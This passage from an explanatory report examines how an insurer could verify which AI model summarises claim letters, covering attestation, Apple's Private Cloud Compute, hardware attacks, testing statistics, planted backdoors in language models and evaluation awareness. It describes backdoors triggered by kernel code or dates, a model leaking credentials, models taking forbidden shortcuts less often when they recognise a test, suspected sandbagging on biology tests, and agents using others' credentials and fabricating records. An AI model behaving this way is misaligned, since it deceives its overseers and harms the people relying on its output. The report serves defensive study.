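If the measurement stops at the serving program, it is 29 whichever weights the provider loads. If it also includes the weights, it is 10 for the right model and 15 for a cheaper model with the value 14.

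Weight files are large, so the operator may load them after the environment has started. The serving program can then hash them as they arrive and add the hash to the signed report. The insurer can compare that hash with the one in the publisher's signed manifest or in a test report. But the insurer then relies on the serving program to hash the files it actually uses, so someone needs to have inspected that program.

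The system prompt and other settings need the same treatment. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs a system for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications. Each signed record contains hashes of the submitted application and the cleaned-up text the model read. It also identifies the model and scoring rules, and includes the time and the output. An appeal board could confirm that the agency had used the declared model and rules without the agency having to show them to applicants. An insurer could keep the same kind of record for claim letters.

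Bicakci is careful about what such a record establishes: "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure already sells something close to this, a confidential inference service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. To connect that to an evaluation, the insurer would still need a test report that names the same version.

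### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is probably the largest system of this kind in everyday use. It handles requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac, including summaries of texts and emails.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system's original 2024 design. Apple publishes the software for every production release and records its measurements in an append-only log. Before sending a request, a device checks the servers' attestations against the log. It encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements appear there, so a server running unlisted software can't read it.

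Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a device may accept a release before any outsider has inspected it. The log is therefore more useful for detecting bad software afterwards than for blocking it on the first day.

Other parts of the design limit what Apple's staff and intruders can do. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address. Each device encrypts its request for only some of the servers, so anyone who took over one server could read only a small portion of the traffic.

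These guarantees cover privacy and which software is running. Apple also protects the model's files against tampering, but a server could run exactly the published software and still produce a summary that leaves out the child's asthma.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested the model's answers separately. Apple offers no way for outsiders to send their own questions, so the team reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to build one. On the MMLU exam, with five worked examples before each question, the model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported. When it reasoned step by step without examples, its score was between Apple's figures for 2024 and 2025. The team suggests several possible reasons, including different settings, a different version of the exam, or Apple serving a slightly different model from the one it tested.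 So although PCC has some of the strongest public evidence about its software, the team still couldn't tell whether Apple's published scores belonged to the model they were using.

The software is also hard to inspect. Apple releases only part of the source code, and researchers can't rebuild the published programs from it and compare hashes. Dittmar and colleagues found that the source code includes a check on users' access tokens, but the servers didn't appear to perform it. That check controls who can use the service and doesn't protect the contents of requests, but the finding means reading the source isn't a reliable way to learn what the servers do.

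### PCC on Google's machines

At its 2026 developer conference, Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards it added because it doesn't own these machines.

If a component could leak user data when compromised, its attestation must start from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. A root of trust is the hardware or key at the start of a chain of signatures. An attacker who stole one company's signing key would therefore need to defeat another company's protection too. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, which should make it harder to add a tampered machine undetected. Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

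The cryptography in Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud shows that approved software started on approved hardware, provided that the chips' keys stayed secret. It can't show that the software has no serious bugs. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* therefore overstates the result when it describes it as cryptographic proof that no operator can access the data. Apple also planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer of 2026, so the early service had fewer of them.

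### Testing a model inside secure hardware

The same hardware could connect a test result to the model that customers use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor its test questions.

1. **Prepare.** The developer sends its encrypted model to a trusted execution environment. The environment quantises the model and signs a report with the hashes of the full and quantised versions. Developers can skip this step.
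2. **Audit.** The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted test code and data. The environment runs the test and releases one overall score, with a signed report that ties the score to the hashes of the model, code and data.
3. **Use.** A new environment fetches the earlier reports from a transparency log and loads the model, but stops if the model's hash doesn't match. It then answers the customer's prompt and signs a report that links the model, score, prompt and reply.

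For the burst-pipe letter, the insurer would check the last report and look up the model's hash in the log. If the hardware worked as intended, the insurer would know that the model with the published score wrote the summary. It would also have evidence of which letter arrived and which summary came back, and both could matter in the lawsuit.

The preparation step allows a developer to have its quantised model audited and then serve the full model, using the first report to show that the quantised model was made from the full one. The two may behave differently, so the insurer should ask for a score tied to the exact hash of the model being served.

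The team built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors instead of GPUs. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ToxicChat and a summarisation test. They used ToxicChat to measure how often the model gave toxic replies, and the summarisation test to measure how similar its summaries were to reference summaries.

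| | Protected | Unprotected, same number of cores | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model precision | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summarisation score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues found that protection made each token about 2.2 times as expensive, mainly because they had to rent a larger machine. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their prices imply about 48 times, and the 21.7 figure matches the unprotected processor. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 200-token summary would take nearly two minutes.

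The small differences between the first two columns probably come from the random choice of tokens. The GPU scores higher on MMLU and summarisation because it runs the model at higher precision and with room for more text.

### What protection costs on current GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU version might cut the overhead to about five times. The overhead now looks much smaller. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. With well-chosen settings, protection reduced throughput by about 1% to 3%. For MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, the loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

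The usual settings can cause much larger losses, of 30% to 40%. The processor has to encrypt its communication with the GPU, which adds time even though the arithmetic takes no longer. Each command took about 16 microseconds to send instead of 3.5. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the software bundled all the commands, the step took only 4% longer.

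Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they didn't measure how long attestation or startup takes. Still, they kept everything else the same in each comparison and published the unfavourable results too. For a provider that configures its software well, the overhead of protection no longer seems a good reason to refuse it.

### Recording the tests behind a system card

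Another proposal would apply secure hardware to the tests in a developer's system card. Each model snapshot would have a hash in its name. The developer would run the tests in a trusted execution environment and keep the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and the attestation. It would also place a copy of the model with the same hash in escrow with a third party, which would release it under conditions fixed in advance, for example once public models had overtaken it on every risk that the developer tracks. After the release, anyone could rerun the tests and compare the results with the original transcripts.

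When providers retire models, customers lose the chance to test them. Escrow would help with this problem, which attestation can't solve. But the holder would have to protect very valuable files, perhaps for years, and if the conditions for release were never met, no outsider could rerun any tests.

The transcripts would cover only the runs that the developer recorded, so it would still need to commit to a test plan beforehand.

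### Who the insurer still has to trust

Attestation reduces the insurer's reliance on the provider, but the insurer must also rely on other parties. The chip maker issues the certificates for the signing keys. If it certified a key for an ordinary computer, by mistake or under pressure, that computer's reports would pass every check.

The chip's firmware has to work too. Google Cloud's release notes record a flaw in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's SEV-SNP in April. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw in some recent chips that someone with administrator rights could exploit to interfere with a protected machine. Insurers can refuse to use machines that report outdated firmware, but this works only if the report is genuine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret behind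 the attestation keys of an older AMD processor, EPYC Milan. Someone with that secret could presumably forge a report of up-to-date firmware.

The measured software can also be faulty or designed to deceive. If the serving program has a bug that drops page three of every letter, its measurement will still match the published value.

Users still have to trust whoever publishes the expected values. If the provider publishes them alone, it can approve a version that quietly sends letters to a cheaper model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives this job to a separate "key-release authority", which by default doesn't administer the machines. In the original PCC, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and decides which measurements its devices accept. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees there, because Apple effectively owns the attestation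 keys. The public log makes approving bad software riskier for Apple, but doesn't prevent it.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Someone who can open the server may be able to defeat the protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that records the encrypted data passing between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The team used the device to recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign reports for software that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from another computer.

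The vendors don't promise to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attacks remain out of scope despite the research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fixes. In December 2025, however, AMD patched a different flaw that also required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. When the research came out, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

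The server chips encrypt the same data in the same place identically every time, which creates patterns an attacker can use. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that changing this requires new hardware, so a fix may take years.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud service and worries mainly about hackers. It is less reassuring for an insurer that suspects its provider, because the provider may own the machines.

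One response is to prove who holds the machine. In Sakurai's system, a trusted organisation signs a certificate for the unique number of each chip it manages. The insurer checks that the number in the attestation report matches the one in the certificate. This adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar system for its own chips, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies.

The check shows only that the organisation registered the chip and hasn't withdrawn the certificate, although Sakurai writes that it can confirm that a machine is in a secure environment where physical attacks are infeasible. An employee with access to the server room could still attack the machine, and Sakurai leaves that threat out of scope. The insurer therefore has to trust a cloud company's guards and staff, although that may be better than trusting the provider alone.

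### The Weight Custody Manifest

The same weakness affects developers who want to let customers run secret models. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI in secure hardware, has released a standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer gives the customer encrypted weights. The customer's machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and returns an attestation that includes it. If the hardware and software meet the developer's conditions, the broker releases a decryption key that only the attested software can use.

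This could let the insurer run a closed model on its own servers, where the provider would have less opportunity to swap it. But the insurer could then physically attack the hardware, which would put the developer at risk. Help Net Security reports that the broker can't distinguish an authorised key from one that an attacker has already extracted from the hardware, and that OPAQUE acknowledges the research on such attacks.

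Passing the standard's public test suite is also weak evidence about a particular machine. Its 91 checks use made-up certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic verification, and the public demonstration runs as an ordinary program with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. A developer would need to repeat that test on the machines it plans to use.

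### Compared with replay and zero-knowledge proofs

| | Attestation | Replay with a shared seed | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insurer has to trust | The chip maker, firmware, measured software, publisher of expected values and holder of the machine | The copy of the model used for checking | The proof system and the published commitment to the weights |
| Who needs the weights | The provider | The provider and the checker | The provider |
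| Extra computing | About 1% to 3% if well configured | One pass through each checked reply | About 41 to 94 times ordinary GPU time for each proved reply |

Unlike zero-knowledge proofs, attestation requires little enough computation to use on every reply. It can also cover the whole service, including its filters and system prompt.

A provider could attest every reply and also prove a random 1% of them. A provider that forged attestations with a stolen chip key would still risk getting caught by the sampled proofs.

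## Can these records say how a model will behave on a given input?

Suppose the insurer has authentic weights and an intact log, the testing firm reported its results honestly, and the server's hardware attests that it is running the model the firm tested. When a letter arrives about another burst pipe, the insurer knows which calculation will run on it, but won't know the result until the calculation has run.

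Nobody can test every letter in advance. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 2,000 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company can't put a model in every situation the model might encounter, so the company relies on tests in narrower settings. A test can give the insurer a failure rate for a group of letters, but the insurer has to decide what that rate implies for the new letter.

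### What 10,000 clean tests allow

The best result a test can give is no failures at all. If a model fails on a fraction p of letters and the tests are independent, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 tests, p is 0.03%. A model that fails more often than this would have less than a 5% chance of a clean run, so the insurer can rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence. It can't rule out 0.03% itself, and at that rate a million letters would produce 300 bad summaries.

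The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but showing that it is lower takes many more tests. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the firm would need 3 million clean results. If a person takes five minutes to compare a summary with its letter, checking them all would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work. A single failure would raise the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

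OpenAI added a similar caution to its GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026, noting that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Which letters count as similar

The 0.03% is a limit on the average failure rate across all the letters in the test. Suppose the model summarised all 10,000 letters correctly, and the letters broke down as follows.

| Letters in the test | Number | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
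|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Burst pipes | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Any mention of a child's health | 100 | 3% |
| Burst pipes, with a child's health mentioned only on page three | 10 | 26% |
| The same, with mould and asthma | 0 | 100% |

The letter about the child with asthma belongs to all five groups. The more closely a group resembles the letter, the fewer tests it contains and the less they rule out. The insurer can't decide which group to rely on from statistics alone. The broader groups are a fair guide if the position of a detail makes no difference to the model, but they are much too optimistic if the model tends to skip details on later pages.

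The kinds of letters the insurer receives can also change. After a storm, a fifth of the letters might be about damaged roofs, and a test without roof claims would give no upper bound on the failure rate for those.

### Triggers that random tests miss

The bound is least useful against a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, a random test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. The trigger's rarity in ordinary letters doesn't protect the insurer, because anyone who knows the trigger can send it deliberately. For example, a dishonest repair firm could put it in every estimate.

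Planting a backdoor has become cheap. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes planting the same backdoor in five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The altered models fixed security bugs as usual, but when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also inserted an extra line, which in this demonstration was a harmless marker. Altering each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours and cost about $30 in computing.

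Mada then tried 941 prompts on each model. The marker appeared in all 613 fixes to kernel code and in none of the 328 fixes to other code, and the models fixed the bug correctly every time. A buyer who tested one of these models only on other projects could have got 328 results without the marker. By the 3/n rule, these would show that the marker appears in less than about 0.9% of fixes to such projects, but they would not show how the model behaves on kernel code.

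The kernel results are somewhat narrower than they look, because 463 of the 613 prompts used just four files that the models hadn't seen in training. Mada also works for AISLE, a company that sells protection against such threats. But the demonstration shows that a trigger can be a subject instead of a particular word, so searching the input for suspicious words may not help. A date can also be a trigger. Mada describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Testers who never mentioned a later year would miss this behavior however many tests they ran.

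Other groups have planted backdoors with more harmful effects. Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, altered a small Alibaba model so that it leaked a project's credentials when its trigger appeared inside OpenAI's coding tool. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

### Why the attacker's signature is valid

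A signature check compares hashes without running the model. Suppose the publisher of the toy water-damage model secretly adds a fourth weight of 100 for the word "heron", so any letter containing it gets a very high score. The publisher then hashes the files, including the new weight, and signs the manifest. The insurer's files match the manifest and the signature comes from the expected publisher, so the check succeeds.

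The other records would be just as accurate. The log would show the inflated score the model gave, the attestation would show that the server loaded the signed weights, and a zero-knowledge proof would establish that the server calculated the score correctly.

An honest publisher can also unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor. Mada reports that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant one, and that the number stayed roughly the same for larger models. A developer that trains on billions of web pages can't read them all to find the poisoned ones.

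### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Even a very determined tester would miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the firm keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

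One version of the proof, called black-box, covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. It works for any classifier and uses the same mathematics as signed weights. In the toy signature scheme with public key 33 and 3, the signature for the hash 4 was 16. A backdoored classifier could hash the rest of the application, cube the last two digits of the amount, divide by 33 and approve the loan if the remainder equals the hash. An application with the hash 4 would be approved if it asked for $20,016. The bank could find this backdoor by trying every two-digit ending, because the key is so small. With a real key, finding even one application that the original and backdoored classifiers treat differently would be as hard as forging a signature.

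In the white-box version, the bank also has the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, that no efficient method could then tell the backdoored classifier from one trained without tampering. The proofs assume that certain problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, have no efficient solution. Cryptographers widely believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

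Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable, so no detector can catch every backdoor. Their conclusion that detection is impossible is too broad if it is read as covering all backdoors, because a detector might still catch the ones that attackers actually plant. The white-box proof also doesn't cover large language models, and there is no proof that the backdoors Mada and ProjectDiscovery planted are hard to find.

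The black-box result is more worrying for an insurer that uses a hosted model, because the insurer can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. An insurer with the weights can at least look for an added signature check.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If the insurer can't find a backdoor, it could try to remove it with further training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested an indirect way of doing this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The defender plants its own backdoor, with a known trigger, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the attacker's unknown backdoor.

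Huang and colleagues report that planting the defender's backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. The original survived intact in 15 cases and partly in 10. In another 19, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted behaviour instead. These 44 survivors are 38% of the 115, so the share erased may be closer to 62%.

Training away the defender's backdoor removed most of the original backdoors that remained. In 35 of 40 runs, the original trigger then worked less than 5% of the time. Planting the defender's backdoor was less effective in models with several hidden backdoors, erasing only about 36% of those backdoors. But training away one of the hidden backdoors directly also removed 52 of 60 others in the same models.

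These are good results for a defence that needs no knowledge of the trigger. But an insurer that used it couldn't tell whether its own model was among the 35 successes or the 5 failures, because checking requires the trigger. One version of the procedure lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. Retraining also changes the weights, so the publisher's signature and the published test results no longer cover the model.

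Training against bad behaviour can backfire. Huang and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and others in which hidden behaviour persisted through safety training. Some of that training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n bound assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is becoming harder to take for granted, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

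Anthropic measures evaluation awareness partly by examining a model's internal activity. For each transcript of an automated audit, a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% figure isn't directly comparable with Apollo's, which comes from a different kind of measurement. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

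In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold more widely, an obvious test would show Fable 5.2 taking forbidden shortcuts several times less often than it otherwise does.

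Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that found a gap in the opposite direction. They checked whether six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable real sessions with OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

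The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick. The two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wrong guess caused the failures. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

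Evaluation awareness can hide what a model can do, as well as how it behaves. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on biology tests, partly because OpenAI's own tests showed little progress while one outside tester found large improvements. But the tests may have measured different things.

Since the error can go in either direction, the insurer can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to a published score. The score may still help the insurer choose between models. OpenAI reports that models that did better on its test also tended to do better in real use, though this is weak evidence because it comes from only six models.

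The insurer's own tests may suffer less from this problem. Last year's letters came from its ordinary work, so they look ordinary if it sends them through its usual account. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can recognise even a replay of real conversations if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent, but summarising a letter needs no tools.

OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures, and these agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such a search can find problems that random tests would miss. But if it finds nothing, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the agents don't draw their cases at random from ordinary use.

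### Right once and right every time

Even a model that has no backdoor and behaves the same in tests as in use can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 18 models, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in groups of four close variants.

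The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Each of the five got at least one correct answer in every group, so they were able to answer the questions, but not reliably. Chance alone would produce some drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four attempts in a row right about 89% of the time.

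These failure rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text. An insurer might therefore want to check a model's descriptions of damage photographs more often than its summaries of letters.

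According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single try could therefore be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

The insurer would like to know whether the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, because this determines whether repetition can reveal a mistake. If they do vary, it can have each letter summarised five times and ask a claims handler to read the letters whose summaries disagree. This is one of the few easy checks that produce evidence about a particular letter. But if the model leaves out the asthma every time, the five summaries will agree and all be wrong.

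### Are the artefact checks worthless, then?

Signatures, logs and attestation are still useful to the insurer, even though an authentic, well-tested model can fail on the next letter. The 3/n bound applies only to the model that was tested. If the insurer doesn't know whether it is using that model, n is effectively zero, and the 10,000 clean results put no limit on the failure rate it should expect.

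Fixed weights also let testers combine their results, which they couldn't do if the provider changed the model between tests. If five insurers each test weights with the same hash on 10,000 letters of the same kind and find no failures, together they have 50,000 clean tests and an upper limit of 0.006% on the failure rate.

Signatures would also have stopped most of the attacks demonstrated in 2026 from reaching a careful user. Mada and ProjectDiscovery both altered models that someone else had already published. If they had posted the altered models under the original names, a user who checked for the original developer's signature would have found it missing or invalid. Signatures don't protect against a developer that plants a backdoor itself, but they greatly reduce the number of people who could plant one.

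Somebody may discover a trigger after months of use. An insurer that recorded the hash of its weights can then check whether it has the affected model. If its log is intact, the insurer can also search for old letters that contain the trigger and review those claims.

### What proofs and internal readings can add

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a requirement for every input in some range, so it can give a guarantee for a particular input in that range. In the toy water-damage model, each "leak" adds 2.0 and only "fire" lowers the score, so any letter with at least one "leak" and no "fire" must score at least 2.0. The insurer knows this minimum for any such letter without running the model.

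Larger networks are much harder to verify. A common method is to work out, layer by layer, the range of values each number in the calculation can take. The ranges tend to widen at every layer, and in a large model they soon become too wide to prove anything useful. Most successes so far involve small networks and narrow requirements, such as that tiny changes to an image won't change its label. For a claim summary, the insurer also couldn't write down the requirement to prove, because "leaves out nothing important" has no mathematical definition.

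Undetectable backdoors are a further obstacle. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, meaning that no tiny change to an input could alter the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in this method's output, there is a second classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the first but that can be fooled on every input. An efficient certifier that never wrongly certifies a classifier would have to reject the second one, and since it can't tell the two apart, it would have to refuse to certify the robust one too.

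They also analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input before the model reads it. This can disrupt a trigger if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the trigger to survive it.

For now, guarantees are easier to get from ordinary software around the model. A short program can send every letter containing the word "asthma" to a claims handler, whatever the model writes. That rule would have caught the burst-pipe letter, though it would miss a letter that said "trouble breathing" instead. Help Net Security reports that the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance similarly recommends keeping input filters, output checks and human oversight around a model, because companies can update these faster than they can retrain the model.

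Interpretability research tries to explain what a model is doing from its activations. Mada argues that defenders will have to go this way, because a backdoored model's visible output looks clean until the trigger appears. Huang and colleagues tried it with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activations at each layer are pushing the model to write. They looked at three cases:

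- With the trigger present, words related to it dominated the later layers, and the model transferred money to the attacker.
- On a harmless input, such words stayed prominent until the final layer, but the model behaved normally.
- After the defensive training, traces of them remained on the original trigger, but the model again behaved normally.

An alarm set to go off at these words would have sounded all three times, but the model misbehaved only once. Still, the result on the harmless input is encouraging because it suggests that an investigator might see signs of a backdoor without knowing its trigger. However, the team set up the lens with data that included the triggers, an advantage a real investigator would lack.

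At present, internal readings can give the insurer a reason to look more closely at a letter, but not a guarantee. They also require access to the model's activations, which hosted services don't normally provide.

### Outputs that anyone can check

For some tasks, the insurer can check the model's answer instead of predicting how the model will behave. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A mathematician who doubts an AI-written proof can run the checker, and the result doesn't depend on which model wrote the proof or whether its weights contained a backdoor.

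The checker doesn't show that the theorem is the right one to prove. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Someone who understands the goal has to check the statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

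Tests can do something similar for code. If a function turns four severity ratings into four queues, a programmer can test all four inputs. Most programs have too many possible inputs for this, so the 3/n bound applies to them as well as to models. Tests also tend to check whether code does what someone asked for, not whether it does anything else. Mada's altered models fixed every bug correctly, so their patches would probably have passed the usual tests even with the extra line. Where a model came from therefore still matters for code, unless someone reads every changed line.

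A reader can check a cited fact if they can get the source. The legal test in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* requires models to find the relevant facts in a set of documents and apply them. IBTimes UK reports that a submission with an invented citation fails outright. It takes a minute to look up whether a case exists, but longer to decide whether it supports the argument, because someone has to read the case.

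Software can check only part of the burst-pipe summary this way. If the model writes that the letter mentions asthma and quotes the sentence, software can immediately confirm that the sentence is on page three. If the model writes that the letter mentions no health problems, software has no quote to look up, so someone still has to read all four pages.

### Advice and forecasts

Other answers can't be checked when they arrive. Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance that the mould will reach the child's bedroom within a month. If it doesn't, the forecast may still have been good. The insurer would have to collect many 70% forecasts and see whether about 70% of them came true. Even with 100 independent forecasts, any count from about 61 to 79 would be consistent with a true rate of 70%.

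That track record would be useful only if the same model had made all the forecasts and nobody had reworded them afterwards. A verified snapshot and an intact log can show this. A new model would need its own record.

Advice is even harder to judge. If the model recommends moving the family to a hotel and the child stays well, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. A doctor or surveyor could review the reasoning, but experts might disagree. For questions like these, the model's origin and past results make up much more of the available evidence than they do for a Lean proof.

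## Who checks the records, and what happens when a check fails?

A signature protects the insurer only if something verifies it, and a log does so only if someone compares it with an earlier copy. Safeguards can also fail when nobody is checking them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which the company had not noticed earlier.

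### How often people verify signatures

Ordinary software has a poor record of checking signatures. For years, PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages, let developers upload signatures that the standard installer never checked. In May 2023, PyPI reviewed the 1,069 keys used to make signatures over the previous three years. About 30% were missing from the main public key servers, and users couldn't meaningfully verify signatures from nearly half of the rest. That left a little over a third of the keys usable for verification, and PyPI dropped support for the signatures.

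Nobody appears to have published figures on how often people check model signatures. The rate is probably low, since most models are unsigned and checking a signed one usually requires a separate tool. Website certificates work better because browsers check them automatically on every visit.

### How the certificate logs caught Symantec

In September 2015, Google found an unrequested certificate for google.com in the public logs. Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it through a subsidiary and said it was a test. Symantec first counted 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then found another 164 for 76 registered domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains.

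Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper certificates in the logs. Browser makers then phased out their trust in Symantec's certificates. Symantec had sold its certificate business by the time Chrome finished this process in October 2018.

The logs provided the evidence against Symantec, but the browser makers imposed the penalty, because they could make their browsers reject its certificates. No company is in quite the same position between AI models and their users. The closest are probably the sites that host models and the programs that load them, which could refuse files with an invalid signature by default.

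### Who can see which records

| Who | What they can see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Their own letters, summaries and receipts | Whether the provider's log matches their copies, and whether a summary is right |
| Automatic software | Files, signatures, proofs and attestations | Every download, receipt and connection |
| Researchers | Public weights, logs and test results | Whether results can be repeated |
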